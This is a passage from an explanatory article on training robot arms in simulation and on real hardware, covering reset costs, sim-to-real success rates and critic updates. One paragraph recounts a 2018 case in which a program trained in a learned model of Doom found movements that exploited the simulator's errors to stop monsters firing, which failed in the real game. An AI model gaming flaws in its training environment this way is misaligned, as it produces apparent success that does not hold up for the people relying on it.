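The program prepares the starting states in advance and rejects any in which objects overlap or the physics is unstable. During training it picks from them at random. The robot learns to succeed first from states near the goal and later from those further away, although nobody sets that order. The robot needs no human demonstrations. Methods given 100 demonstrations made some progress from a narrow range of starting positions but struggled with a wider one.

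On hardware, each of these starting states would require a hard reset. Yin and colleagues recorded 80,000 simulated attempts just to train the final policy, which works from camera images. If a person needed 30 seconds to set up each attempt, the resets alone would take 667 hours.

The policies then controlled a real UR7e arm without any training on it.

| | Peg in hole | Screwing in a table leg | Inserting a drawer |
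|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, exact object positions | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Simulation, camera images | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Real arm, camera images | 85% | 56% | 15% |
| Real arm, success at first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |
| Successes per minute on the real arm | 1.49 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The real arm often dropped the peg and then recovered without human help. It inserted the peg in 85 per cent of attempts, but in only 22 per cent without dropping it first. Practice from many different starting states probably helped it recover, because a dropped peg looks much like a state the policy had already seen.

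Success in simulation did not reliably predict success on the real arm. The policy that used camera images did best on the drawer in simulation and worst on it in reality. A policy trained only on 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2 per cent of attempts, but the comparison is uneven because the other policy had learned from 80,000 simulated attempts. OmniReset works only for moving a single rigid object to a known goal, and it is unclear whether it would extend to two arms or a hand with fingers.

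A simulator can also contain errors that a robot learns to exploit, especially if the simulator is a neural network. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2018 case in which a program learned to play the video game Doom inside a learned model of the game. The program found movements that kept the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, but those movements did not work in the real game. A robot that learned such a trick in simulation would fail as soon as it tried the trick on hardware.

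Recorded failures, like those Recovery RL learns from, can also replace new ones. But they reduce the total number of failures only if the recordings already exist or several robots or training runs can share them.

### What training on the real robot adds

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) split the learning between simulation and the real robot. In simulation, they produce mistakes on purpose by alternating between an expert policy and weaker versions of it, and by adding short bursts of random commands. A network learns from this data to predict what an action will lead to and how good the resulting state is. On the real robot, the program updates only the first prediction. It keeps the second because a peg close to the hole and lined up with it is better than one far away, even if the simulator had the friction wrong.

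The robot plans by comparing the predicted results of many action sequences, so its performance improves as its predictions do. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, Levy and colleagues substantially improved performance on inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg, and walking on a slippery slope and on foam. Policies transferred directly from simulation had failed at these tasks. Half an hour allows at most 180 ten-second attempts, but if every attempt failed and took two minutes to clear up, recovery would take six hours.

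Some tasks are hard to simulate. Hu and colleagues ran their swinging experiment entirely on hardware because the ropes' movement was too complex to model. They reused early failures by first recording 50,000 steps of mostly poor attempts and training the critic on them before a new policy started. The version without this preparation improved most slowly.

Training on the real robot can also make a policy worse, and As and colleagues explain why it helps to update the policy less often than the critic. If each critic update removes 10 per cent of the critic's remaining error, a policy updated after every critic update learns from a critic with 90 per cent of its error left. Waiting for 20 critic updates reduces that to 12 per cent.

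A race-car episode in their experiments lasted about four seconds, so the manual reset after it could easily take longer than the drive. Training in simulation first therefore does not remove the choice between a bold and a cautious learner. If it cut both learners' running time and failures in the invented example to a tenth, the break-even recovery time would still be 22.5 seconds. With two-minute recoveries, however, the bold learner would take 26 minutes longer than the cautious one, instead of more than four hours longer.
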